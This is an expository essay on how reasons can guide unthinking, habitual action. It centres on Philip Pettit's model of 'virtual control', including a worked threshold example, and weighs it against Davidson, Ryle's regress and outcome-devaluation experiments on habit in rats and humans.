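# Reasons that guide action without being thought of: virtual control and its rivals

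## Reasons for action and the problem of unthinking behaviour

A reason for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, and people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour by citing such reasons. Yet they do most things without thinking about reasons. A woman sees the last bus about to pull out, and runs. That evening a friend rings to ask whether she can help him move house on Saturday, and she agrees before he has finished the sentence. She deliberates in neither case. If asked the next day, though, she would say that she ran because it was the last bus, and agreed because he is a friend who needed help. Philosophers of action disagree about what such answers describe, and about whether they can be true of someone who was not thinking of those reasons when she acted.

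Most of our actions may be of this sort. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on habitual action, quote William James's 1899 guess that at least ninety-nine hundredths of our activity is automatic and habitual. They point out that even if he was wrong by half, habit would still pervade human agency. They think philosophy neglected habit because philosophers explained action by reasons and took habits to be unresponsive to reasons.

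### The terms

A consideration is a fact, or something the agent takes to be a fact, that could count for or against an act, such as that this is the last bus or that the driver sometimes waits. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts for or against the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains this roughly in terms of what a well-informed, impartial observer would judge. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent in fact acted, good or bad. If the woman misread the timetable and three more buses are due, "it's the last bus" may well be her motivating reason for running, even though it was never a normative reason to run.

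The encyclopedia entry adds that an agent takes her motivating reason to favour what she does. It isn't obvious that someone acting on impulse takes anything to favour her action, though some such restriction is useful. Schlosser observes in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* that subliminal influences can help to cause a choice, but nobody chooses in the light of them. Schlosser is willing to call every such cause a "motivating" reason, and reserves "the agent's reasons" for what the agent takes to justify the act. The entry's narrower definition excludes subliminal influences from motivating reasons.

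To deliberate is to consciously bring considerations to mind and decide in light of them. A habit is a learned tendency to respond to a familiar situation without deliberating. Habits need not be rigid. Bermúdez and Felletti point out that people who reach for a coffee cup out of habit still adjust the movement each time to where the cup is.

Habits are one kind of disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A disposition is present even when the conditions are not. According to one theory of desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for Janet to want a mango is for her to be disposed to do whatever she believes will get her one, such as going to the fridge or the shop. She has that disposition even while she is asleep. Describing a disposition generally requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had things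 been different. For example, "If there had been another bus in five minutes, she would have walked" may be true even though she never considered the next bus.

### Three claims that conflict

The difficulty about unthinking behaviour comes from three claims, each of which looks reasonable by itself:

- People often act for reasons without deliberating.
- A reason for which someone acts must help to explain why she acts.
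- A consideration that is not in the agent's mind explains nothing about what she does.

These claims don't contradict each other without a further step, because an act without deliberation can still involve thought. Schlosser imagines Sue, who jumps into a river to save a drowning child. She has no time to weigh pros and cons, but she is presumably thinking only of the child's danger, so her case is consistent with all the claims. His other example is harder. Pete takes an umbrella, perhaps out of habit, because there are thick clouds overhead. Schlosser thinks that Pete too takes something as his reason. Suppose, however, that Pete sees the sky and reaches for the umbrella while thinking about lunch, and the weather never crosses his mind. If he can still be acting for the reason that it looks like rain, then at least one of the claims is false.

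One option is to say that Pete and the woman running for her bus are not acting for reasons in the full sense. Butterfill (2001) takes this view in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*. He asks whether someone who misses a bus by a wide margin was running because she thought she could reach it in time, or because she thought the driver might see her and wait. Probably she had neither thought, only dismay. There could still be particular reasons why she ran, and without them she would not have run. Butterfill calls such behaviour "information-based but unreflective". It occurs because it is in fact reasonable, whereas an action done for reasons occurs because the agent finds it reasonable. Christine Korsgaard's view is also restrictive. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, she holds that people act for a reason only if they recognise a consideration as a reason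 and this recognition moves them. How much ordinary conduct such views exclude depends on how often people recognise considerations as reasons. If James was even partly right, a great deal of it might turn out not to be done for reasons.

Someone could instead give up the requirement that reasons explain actions. In saying "he's a friend", the woman would then be justifying her saying yes, or making clear that she stands by it, without saying what caused it.

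The remaining option is to deny that a consideration has to be in mind to explain behaviour. Philip Pettit, the main proponent of virtual control, holds that habit produces the behaviour and the consideration would correct it if it went wrong. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder also deny that the consideration has to be in mind, but they think the reason contributes to the unthinking act itself. They and Pettit therefore disagree about whether the clouds had to contribute anything to Pete's reaching for the umbrella.

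### Davidson's "because"

The easiest way to avoid the problem would be to drop the demand for explanation. The standard argument against doing so comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Davidson starts with what he calls a primary reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view, he has done one thing that fits both descriptions, but his reason explains it only as flipping the switch, and he had no reason to alert the prowler.

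A primary reason shows what the agent saw in favour of the act. Davidson argues that this isn't enough to explain the act, because a person can have a reason for doing something and yet do it for a different reason. Suppose the woman at the bus stop has also promised her doctor to take more exercise. The promise gave her a reason to run, but it may have had nothing to do with why she ran. The reason she acted on differs from the reasons she merely had in that she ran *because* of it. An account that omits this connection can list every reason she had for running without explaining why she ran.

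Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an act by fitting it into an intelligible pattern. One of their examples is a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. He knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how one signals, and in that setting raising his arm is signalling. Davidson grants that this redescribes the act. But it shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, and he might have raised it for a different reason. Insisting that the pattern explains the act doesn't help, because a cause and its effect also form a well-understood pattern, and anyone who means a different pattern needs to explain what it is.

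Habit makes Davidson's point more pressing. Bermúdez and Felletti mention a group of Soviet soldiers on a secret mission to Cuba who got off the plane and marched away in perfect formation. Out of habit, they did what they had reason not to do. On a parade ground, the same habit would have led them to do what they had reason to do, and a spectator could not have told from the marching alone whether their reasons had anything to do with it. The same doubt arises about every habit that serves a person well.

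Davidson concluded that the reason must be a cause of the act. Many of his contemporaries had been convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the dispute, he was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. The step from "because" to "cause" still has critics. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that a causal theory can explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another only by adding that some reasons move her more strongly, and that philosophers who reject the causal theory can say this too. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, complains that Davidson's answer has made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of what she does.

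These objections do not undermine the original requirement that the woman ran because of her reason. One can accept this requirement and still doubt that the reason must have produced the running. Virtual control depends on there being another way for her to have run because of her reason.

Davidson never required the agent to think her reason through. The premises from which her act would follow are part of his analysis of what it is to have acted for that reason, and she need not have reasoned from them.

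### The regress argument

Many acts are plainly done for reasons without any conscious deliberation beforehand. That is why, as far as Schlosser knows, nobody holds a pure form of the view that whoever acts for a reason must have deliberated first, if only very fast. The regress argument shows that even a creature that deliberated tirelessly could not meet this requirement.

Gilbert Ryle gave the argument its classic form in his 1945 paper "Knowing How and Knowing That". He was attacking the doctrine that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers some proposition about how to act. Ryle replies that one can also consider a proposition intelligently or stupidly. If considering it intelligently requires an earlier act of considering, no intelligent act could ever begin. He also argues that an agent who has considered a rule still has to apply it to the case in front of her, and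 that the doctrine's own definition of intelligence prevents this step from counting as intelligent.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates the problem of application with assembly instructions. To follow them, one must know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every skilled performance needed instructions, that knowledge would need instructions too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing-how is prior to knowing-that. According to a supplement on Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used "knowing-how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without consulting maxims, and "knowing-that" to mean consulting them.

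In 2012, Arpaly and Schroeder applied the same reasoning to deliberation. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. The woman might stop at the kerb to think because a taxi would be expensive and she isn't sure she can catch the bus. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, she would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*. She could never begin, because each deliberation would require an earlier one. So if anyone ever acts for a reason, people sometimes act for reasons without deliberating first.

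The premise to resist is that deliberation is itself done for reasons, since thinking may just start. Jason Stanley, who holds that skill is a form of knowledge of facts, responds similarly to Ryle's regress. He argues that calling up knowledge is automatic, so it can go well or badly, but not intelligently or stupidly. *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) answers him with two cases. Forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic but still blameworthy. And when someone asks Suzy whether a party will go well, it is smart of her to remember that Jack, who tends to spoil parties, is out of town, but it would be stupid of her to check for an alien invasion.

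The birthday case doesn't quite bear on deliberation, because nobody forgets a birthday *for* a reason, even when she deserves blame for forgetting. Suzy's case is a better example. She thinks of Jack because he matters to the question, without first deliberating about whether to think of him.

The argument therefore establishes only that some activity guided by reasons is undeliberated. It doesn't follow that running for a bus is an example, since the undeliberated activity might be confined to small steps within thinking. It also doesn't follow that an agent can act for a reason without any awareness of it. Peter Railton (2004), and later Arpaly and Schroeder, also raised a regress against views like Korsgaard's, but that argument depends on the extra premise that recognising a reason is itself something the agent does for a reason. A defender of such views could reply that recognition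 is a state the agent is in, or something that happens to her.

Above all, the argument includes no account of how the guidance works. *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* concedes that one could stop the regress by supposing that knowledge guides people directly, without their first deciding to consult it or thinking of it afresh, but rejects that supposition on other grounds. Bob is stuck on a mathematical puzzle. He knows that restating such puzzles in a certain form often helps, and he would say so at once if asked. But nobody asks, the restatement never occurs to him, and he fails. So a consideration can be available on request and still have no influence on what a person does. Anyone who thinks that unthought-of considerations govern behaviour has to explain how Pete's clouds differ from Bob's piece of mathematics.

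### Background and foreground

A first step towards an answer is to separate what explains a choice from what the chooser attends to. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith drew this distinction for desires in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990). A desire is in the background of a choice when it is part of what moves the agent. It is also in the foreground only if she treats the fact that she has the desire as a reason for choosing as she does. Pettit and Smith argue that desires are always in the background of choice but often not in the foreground. When the woman agrees to help on Saturday, any thought she has is about her friend and his boxes, not her own wish to help him. Yet the wish explains her answer, because without it his predicament would not have moved her.

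In one of Schlosser's examples, Mona is wondering whether to spend a weekend in Paris. She gives weight to the exhibition at the Louvre and to never having been there, but none to her desire to go. Only in exceptional cases does a person treat a desire itself as a reason. For example, someone with an obsessive desire may take the fact that she has it as a reason to seek professional help.

Schlosser also worries that if desires are among our reasons and usually stay in the background, we usually don't have our reasons fully in view when we act. He thinks it helps to treat the desire as a background condition that explains why the agent takes her friend's need as a reason, but isn't a reason itself. This eases the worry but makes the distinction less helpful for Pete. On Schlosser's version, something outside the agent's attention helps to explain her choice, but she is aware of her reason,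 her friend's need, throughout.

Pete is not thinking of the clouds at all. A further difference, on either version, is that a background desire helps to produce the choice, whereas the sight of the sky may only have set off a habit. Pettit and Smith's distinction shows that a choice can be explained by something the person is not attending to. It is a stronger claim that a consideration could control what someone does even when it is out of mind and plays no part in producing the action.

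## How virtual control works

The idea of virtual control began as an answer to a problem with applying economic models outside markets. Rational-choice theorists explain most behaviour there by self-interest. They predict, for example, that people will help others less the more they must give up to do so. But friends and relatives don't usually seem to think about one another this way. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, points out that people ask for help by appealing to loyalty, fair play or a shared past, and that appealing only to the other person's advantage could be a serious insult. He doubts that such talk is a cover for selfish motives. He thinks it would be a miracle if it gave people such stable expectations of one another while their real motives were systematically different.

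Explanations by self-interest therefore seem to require a kind of mind that people mostly don't have outside the market. Pettit proposed a way round this in his 1995 essay "The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus" (homo economicus is the rational, self-interested agent of economic theory), and the 2000 paper restates it. According to the summary of a later version, *The virtual reality of homo economicus* (2010), the economic mind has a "virtual presence" even in generating actions on which it has no actual impact. A dissertation on the essay, *Rationality and Self-Interest in Pettit's Model of Virtual Reality* (2013), treats this as the essay's central claim and describes it as surprising that so few commentators have examined it.

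### From habit to deliberation

For the sake of argument, Pettit grants that self-interest has little or no influence on people's thinking outside markets. He calls this the worst case for his view, and he doubts that things are so extreme. He aims to show that self-interest could have a controlling role even then.

At first, habit and cultural expectations produce the act. An agent gives a friend routine help when asked. She returns a phone message, even though she has nothing useful to tell the caller, because ignoring it would be rude. She may go on like this for years, until something about a situation signals that acting in the usual way may harm her interests too much. This signal, the alarm, makes her stop and think about those interests, much as a pilot switches from automatic to manual control. She will then act to protect them "generally if not invariably"; some people knowingly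 sacrifice their interests.

When there is no alarm, self-interest makes no difference to what an agent decides. Pettit still counts it as virtually present, because an alarm would have led the agent to consider it.

An alarm has to convey information to someone who isn't thinking about her own interests at the time. Pettit names four kinds of fact that could do this. Suppose that Ana habitually says yes when her friends ask for favours. Any of these facts might make her stop:

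- The situation isn't routine. A friend who normally asks for lifts asks her to guarantee a loan.
- She has had a bad experience with this kind of situation. The last time she helped someone move house, it took the entire weekend.
- Her peers do better than she does. Her sister has much the same friends, but has most of her weekends free.
- Her own conduct has drifted while the circumstances have stayed the same. She used to drop friends at the station when they were flying somewhere, and now she drives them all the way to the airport.

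These facts are only rough signs of how burdensome a favour will be. An unfamiliar request may take only ten minutes, in which case Ana stops to think and then agrees anyway. A familiar one may turn out to be ruinous, though nothing alerted her. But relying on rough signs helps the model greatly, because Ana doesn't have to work out the burden of each favour before she agrees to it. If she did, she would be considering her interests every time, and they would no longer be on standby.

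The comparison with peers fits this picture less well. To notice that her sister has more free time, Ana must be paying some attention to how well she is doing herself. But she may make the comparison on a quiet evening, not while a friend is asking her for something. Her interests could then still be absent from the decision, though not from her thinking in general.

Signals are no use unless people respond to them. Pettit says that whether they do is wholly an empirical matter, but he relies on received opinion, not experiment, to argue that they do. He cites the view, held by most Western political thinkers for two thousand years, that few people resist temptation. Plato's ring of Gyges makes its wearer invisible, so he can serve his own interests without being punished, and the traditional lesson is that nobody can be trusted with it.

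This supports the last step of the model much better than the earlier ones. It suggests that people who have seen a chance to gain will usually take it. But Ana's difficulty is that she might not see that a habit has stopped serving her, and the ring of Gyges has no bearing on that. If people exploit their opportunities as reliably as the tradition holds, we would also expect them to think of their own interests fairly often, whereas the model assumes that outside markets they seldom do. Pettit doesn't need the assumption to be true, since he adopts it only as a worst case. Still, the more of the tradition one accepts, the less is left for *virtual* self-interest to explain. Evidence about whether people correct habits that have stopped serving them would be more useful than proverbs about power.

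He also allows in a note that the model may hold only in some settings, for example in people's more public dealings but not in family life.

### A rule with a threshold

On Pettit's account, people follow ordinary considerations such as friendship only as long as doing so keeps them above a certain level of self-interest, which varies from person to person. One can write this as a rule. Let *c* be the cost of an act as the agent estimates it, however roughly, from whatever signals reach her. Let *t* be her threshold, the highest cost she will bear without stopping to think. Then:

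- if *c* ≤ *t*, she acts from habit;
- if *c* > *t*, she deliberates.

The rule determines only whether she deliberates. If she does, what she decides depends on how she sees the situation. The rule relies on her estimate of the cost, so she can follow it perfectly and still agree to something that costs her far more than *t*. She need not calculate this estimate. Ordinarily, *c* stays below *t* simply because nothing about the request strikes her as unusual.

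Suppose Ana's threshold is four hours, and her friends make 100 requests over a few years. Ninety-five take four hours or less, and she agrees to them all from habit. Five take longer. She notices that four of them will, but the fifth, "a quick hand with some shelves", sounds routine, so she agrees from habit and it takes up her whole Saturday. She thinks about the four and refuses three. She accepts the last of the four, knowing how long it will take, because the friend is ill.

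| Requests | Number | Does Ana consider her own interests? | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours or less | 95 | No | Yes |
| Over four hours, not noticed | 1 | No | Yes |
| Over four hours, noticed | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Over four hours, noticed | 3 | Yes | No |

The number of acts that self-interest changes is the number of requests, multiplied by the share that exceed the threshold, the share of those that she notices, and the share of those that she refuses:

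100 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 3.

Ana refuses only three requests in a hundred partly because her friends rarely ask for more than four hours of her time. Suppose they become more demanding, and 40 of their next 100 requests would take longer than that. If she notices and refuses at the same rates as before, she will notice 32 of these and refuse 24. Her dispositions are the same in both periods. She does what her friends ask up to about four hours, but for a long time hardly anyone asked for more. So self-interest can limit a whole pattern of behaviour while changing very few of the acts that make it up.

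The limit is unreliable, because she refuses only 60 per cent of the requests that exceed it (0.8 × 0.75). The degree of control depends entirely on those two rates. If Ana noticed only one expensive request in ten, it would be strange to say that her interests were controlling anything.

Below the threshold, changes in how burdensome a favour is don't affect whether Ana agrees to it. If a favour that used to take an hour now takes three, she still agrees, but if it goes up by another two hours, to five, she may well refuse.

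This gives a different prediction from the one rational-choice theorists usually make, that people help less as helping becomes more burdensome. Across a population, though, the two predictions can look alike. Imagine 100 people, ten with a threshold of one hour, ten with a threshold of two, and so on up to ten hours. A three-hour request exceeds the thresholds of 20 people, and a four-hour request exceeds those of 30. Each additional hour makes another ten people stop and think, so the total amount of help would fall gradually even though no individual responds gradually. Pettit thinks that differences between people's thresholds matter for predictions about individuals, but needn't affect explanations of what a population does.

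If an economist sets Ana's threshold wherever she happens to start refusing, it explains nothing to say that she refused because the request exceeded her threshold. Pettit raises this worry about circularity in a note and leaves it unresolved. He compares it to a problem for Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people settle for an option that is good enough. The theorist has to determine what level counts as good enough for them. One remedy would be to estimate Ana's threshold from one batch of requests and use it to predict how often she agrees to requests in another. A single answer would be weak evidence, because the model allows for both missed alarms and deliberate self-sacrifice. If she agrees to spend six hours painting a friend's kitchen, either could be the explanation.

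### Virtual and unconscious self-interest

Pettit denies that his model is a claim about unconscious motives. Such a claim would mean that Ana thinks she is helping a friend but is unconsciously looking after herself. He contrasts his model with a remark by the economist Gary Becker, who wrote in 1976 that the economic approach doesn't assume that people are conscious of their efforts to maximise, or that they can describe the reasons for the patterns in their behaviour. Becker added that this fits with the emphasis on the subconscious in modern psychology. Pettit takes Becker to come close to holding that people are self-interested without knowing it.

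On the unconscious view, Ana pursues her own advantage every time she agrees, perhaps by building up favours to call in later. On Pettit's view, her friend's need moves her, and her own advantage has no influence unless helping threatens to become too burdensome. Ana says yes to all 95 easy requests on either view, but the two views explain her agreement differently.

Everyone admits that people sometimes fall short of the standards they profess because meeting them would require a sacrifice, and that they may hide this from themselves. Pettit objects that the unconscious view turns this occasional failing into the normal human condition. He finds that about as implausible as classical Freudianism, and suspects that most economists would be shocked to learn that they were committed to it.

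The objection may be too quick as a response to what Becker wrote. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to describe how, and she isn't deceiving herself. Pettit accepts something similar, since he holds that decision theory doesn't specify how people maximise and so doesn't imply that they calculate. He is entitled to object only to the narrower claim that people are pursuing their own advantage even when they sincerely give some other reason. If that claim is true, people are constantly wrong about why they act, whether or not they are hiding anything from themselves. That would be surprising, but this doesn't refute the claim, and someone who already distrusts people's explanations of themselves will find it less surprising than Pettit does.

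The threshold offers a more direct way to compare the two views. If Ana unconsciously weighs costs against benefits every time, then increasing the time a favour takes from one hour to three should make her refuse at least a few requests she would otherwise have accepted. If her interests are only on standby, the increase should make no difference. Testing this would require observing the same person over many requests, since population averages won't distinguish the two views. Even then the test might fail, because a defender of the unconscious view could reply that Ana values keeping a friend far more than three hours of her time, so small increases in the time required never change her decision. She would then behave very much like someone with a threshold, even though she was unconsciously weighing every request.

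### Two uses of the model

The philosopher David Lewis described something like virtual control before Pettit did, when writing about conventions such as driving on the right. Drivers mostly follow this convention out of blind habit, and may never have considered the coordination problem it solves. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Lewis maintains that such an act can still be rational, and that the agent's beliefs and desires can explain it, even though the agent gave them no thought. If the habit ever stopped serving the agent's desires according to his beliefs, it "would at once be overridden and corrected by conscious reasoning."

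Lewis's claim is bolder than Pettit's because it contains no threshold, allows for no exceptions, and says the correction comes "at once". Anyone who has driven abroad and turned into the wrong lane on an empty road, despite knowing which side people drive on there, has reason to doubt that the correction is always immediate. Lewis's claim applies only when a habit stops serving the agent "according to his beliefs". If a driver hasn't realised that he has crossed into a country where people drive on the left, his habit of driving on the right no longer serves him, but he doesn't believe that it has failed him, so Lewis's remark doesn't imply that he will correct it.

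The more important difference is that Lewis describes the unconsidered beliefs and desires as the agent's *reasons for action*. Pettit interprets this remark in terms of standby causes, and adds that the desires happen to be self-regarding. But Lewis's wording covers desires of any kind, including Ana's desire to be a good friend and Pete's desire to stay dry, so it suggests a second use for the model.

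In the first use, Pettit's in 1995 and 2000, self-interest is a backup to the other reasons that move the agent. In the second, the agent's own reasons are a backup to a habit that runs without thought. Suppose Pete reaches for his umbrella under a dark sky while thinking about lunch. On the second use, habit moves his arm, and the prospect of rain is the backup. If he picked up the umbrella and found it broken, he would stop and think about getting wet. If it occurred to him that he would be indoors all day, he would put it back.

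This also explains how Pete's clouds differ from the mathematics that Bob knew but failed to use. No alarm connected Bob's difficulty with the puzzle to what he knew. Pete's case is different if, and only if, the rain *would* come to mind, without anyone asking, when his habit was about to fail him.

Pettit's paper doesn't keep the two uses entirely apart. It describes people as moved by ordinary considerations like friendship, and also as doing the expected thing "without thinking about it". Sometimes Ana agrees because she thinks of her friend's trouble, and only her own interests are on standby. At other times she says yes before he has finished asking, and then the friendship may be on standby too. If the caller had spent months spreading lies about her, she would have caught herself and wondered why she was helping him. There would then be two considerations behind the same habit, and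 each would lead her to correct it in different circumstances.

Pettit allows that considerations other than self-interest could have the same function. The moral justifiability of a practice, for example, might keep people to it when they began to stray. But he thinks self-interest will generally outweigh such considerations if they conflict, since otherwise there would be no reason to single it out.

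Only the second use bears directly on whether people act for reasons they aren't thinking of. When Ana helps a friend because he needs it, she already has a motivating reason, and her interests only limit how much she will help, as a veto. Nobody would say that she helped him *because* it took less than four hours. (Standby self-interest isn't always a veto. It also favours driving on the right, and would lead a driver who strayed to the left to move back.) Pete has no other apparent reason for taking his umbrella, so if the prospect of rain wasn't his reason, he may not have acted for any reason at all. Pettit could therefore be right about self-interest and friendship even if Pete didn't act for that reason.

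The second use does have the advantage of not requiring a general view about how selfish people are. It assumes only that the person cares about whatever the habit is good for and would notice if it stopped being good for that.

Pettit's later work on action might seem to support the second use, since it also emphasizes what would have happened in other circumstances. In his lecture *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)* (2017), he defends what he calls the control model, on which acting involves controlling for an effect and not just producing it. In one of his examples, a person holding a weight on a rope wants to drop it and believes that letting go will do so. If wanting this makes her so nervous that she loses her grip, her desire and belief have caused her to let go, but her letting go isn't an action. It would be an action only if the same desire and belief would lead her to let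 go in more or less any variant of the situation in which she was able to and it still made sense by her own lights.

But this requirement is in addition to causation. In the rope case, the desire and belief still have to cause the act, and they also have to be of a kind that would have done so reliably. In Pete's case, as the second use describes it, the prospect of rain doesn't cause anything on the day. So someone could accept the whole control model and still deny that the rain had anything to do with why he reached for the umbrella.

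## Whether people correct habits that stop serving them

If virtual control is real, people should notice when a habit stops serving what they care about and change what they do. Psychologists have tested something close to this for decades, first in rats and later in people.

Correction can fail in three ways. Suppose Pete knows his umbrella is broken but still reaches for it on his way out. In a *missed signal*, it doesn't occur to him that the umbrella is broken. In an *ignored signal*, it does occur to him, but he takes the umbrella without thinking further. In a *failed stop*, he decides to leave the umbrella behind but then finds it in his hand at the bus stop. If he thinks it over and takes the umbrella to be mended, nothing has failed. Missed signals are the worst for Pettit's account because the consideration stays on standby when it should become active. In a failed stop, every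 step works except carrying out the decision.

### The outcome-devaluation test

In the usual experiment, researchers train an animal to make some response for a reward, make the reward unwanted, and then see whether the response continues. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then let them eat pellets until they are full, or make them feel sick after eating some, and return them to the lever. Pressing now produces nothing, so the rats can't learn from new pellets that they no longer want them. Rats with moderate training press less once the food is unwanted, but rats with very long training keep pressing.

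Psychologists who use this test call the second pattern a habit. By that definition, nobody could have virtual control over a habit, because a response that changed with the value of its outcome wouldn't be a habit. But if a habit is only a learned tendency to respond without deliberating, it's an open question whether people correct their habits.

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the test for people in a brain scanner. One abstract picture meant pressing a certain button could earn M&Ms, and another meant a different button could earn corn chips. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, and participants could press as often as they liked. Sixteen people had two eight-minute sessions on one day, and another sixteen had twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the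 foods until it was no longer pleasant, and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards.

The one-day group pressed less for the food they were tired of, while the three-day group kept pressing for both foods. The researchers excluded one outlier from the three-day group, but the difference remained statistically significant with that person included.

The people who kept pressing had plenty of time to stop, so they don't seem to have tried to stop and failed. They also knew how they felt about the food, but we can't tell from response rates whether that didn't come to mind as they pressed, or whether it did and they pressed anyway.

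### Attempts to repeat the result

De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, expecting longer training to make people less flexible. The last two closely followed the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues, but outside a scanner.

| People | Task | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
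| 72 | Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press keys to earn coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points |
| 64 | Press keys for M&Ms and corn chips | One day or three | Participants ate their fill of one food |
| 51 | Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | One day or three | Participants ate their fill of one food |

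De Wit and colleagues did not find in any of their five experiments that longer training reliably made people worse at stopping responses that no longer served them. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses by 74 per cent on average for the disconnected wrist and by 2 per cent for the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most practice did no worse than those with the least. In the fourth experiment, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, but the three-day group was just as sensitive to having eaten their fill.

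This supports virtual control only if the participants had habits to correct. Someone who has been thinking about M&Ms all along will stop pressing when she has had enough of them, but the thought of them was guiding her throughout. Pettit needs a person who presses without thinking of the reward and still stops when she no longer wants it. De Wit and colleagues think healthy people may form such habits in the laboratory and easily override them. But they also think the training may have been too short to form habits, and cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254.

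Their last experiment offers a little evidence to separate these possibilities. When participants rated how automatic their pressing had felt, the three-day group agreed more strongly than the one-day group that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. Yet they corrected themselves just as well, which is roughly what virtual control predicts. However, the groups didn't differ significantly on the other three questions about automaticity, or on the four combined, so I wouldn't give this result much weight.

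Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, tried to settle the matter by repeating the food experiment outside the scanner, with more than 300 people in four laboratories and an analysis registered in advance. No laboratory found a significant effect of training length. They also combined their results with those of the earlier food experiments to measure how much people adjusted when they no longer wanted a food. The standardised effect was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

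The averages in the multi-laboratory study hid people who never adjusted. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report in *The evaluation of devaluation* that most participants barely changed their pressing, whichever group they were in. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day of the task is enough to create a habit. If so, most people failed to correct a habit less than an hour old, which would count heavily against virtual control.

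Vázquez-Millán and colleagues propose instead that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been saving it for later, or pressing because they were bored. If so, any habit they had was still serving them. To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now reduce participants' earnings. Of the 107 people they analysed, 71 clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted a little. More practice seemed to help, since 40 of the 52 people with three days' training clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day's.

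The people who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the multi-laboratory data, they found the same relation, but it was weak (a correlation of about 0.2). So lingering appetite probably explains some of the apparent failures to adjust, but not most of the variation between people. Researchers can account for it by checking separately whether each person still wants the reward. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* does this by telling people that one of their piggy banks is full, then having them collect coins without the pictures that normally prompt them.

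Other attempts to produce inflexible habits in the laboratory have mostly failed too. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, neither five times as much training nor a distracting task during training made people more likely to persist. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that three days' training had no effect on the results of a related test, which changes whether responding affects getting the reward.

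Training in daily life gave a different result. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* turned the task into a game on participants' phones, and longer training made people less sensitive to the loss of a reward's value. Yet the people who engaged most with the game, and so had the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay flexible. Repetition alone evidently doesn't determine whether people stop correcting themselves. How much they care about what they are doing may also matter, though people who chose to play more probably differed in other ways.

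None of these experiments tests the hardest step for virtual control, which is noticing that a habit has stopped being useful. The experimenter disconnects the electrode, or puts a warning on the screen that gold now costs money, so participants don't have to discover the change for themselves. Nobody tells Ana when her favours to friends start taking up her weekends. The results are evidence about whether people act on an alarm, but much weaker evidence about whether the alarm would go off without the experimenter's help.

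### How quickly correction comes

Failures to correct a habit are easiest to see when people have to hurry. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments that control how long participants have to prepare a response. Participants made the habitual response, even though it was now wrong, when they had to respond very fast, but made the right one when they had more time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents another task that brought out inflexible responses in a single session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants from one version of the experiment and about 30 per cent from another, and they haven't yet checked whether the task predicts habits in real life.

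The experiments on preparation time are better evidence for virtual control than the slower ones, because they show that there was a habit to correct. People tended to make the old response, and overrode it when given more time. But they were trying to respond correctly throughout. Someone who isn't paying attention might take much longer to start correcting a habit, or never start.

Time pressure doesn't always stop people from correcting a habit, either. At the end of their last experiment, de Wit and colleagues showed each picture for 0.8 seconds and told participants to respond only for the snack they still preferred. Over 27 showings of each picture, participants pressed an average of 22.5 times for the snack they wanted and 2.6 times for the other. Three days of training made no significant difference to these results.

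### Stale popcorn

The habits in the snack experiments were at most three days old. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) studied a habit people already had, eating popcorn at the cinema. They gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People with a strong habit ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, while people with weaker habits ate less of the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, even people with strong habits ate less if the popcorn was stale.

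In a second experiment, the researchers asked some people to eat with their non-dominant hand. This made people with strong habits eat less of the stale popcorn, even in the cinema. Switching hands stopped them from making the usual movement automatically, but gave them no new information about the popcorn.

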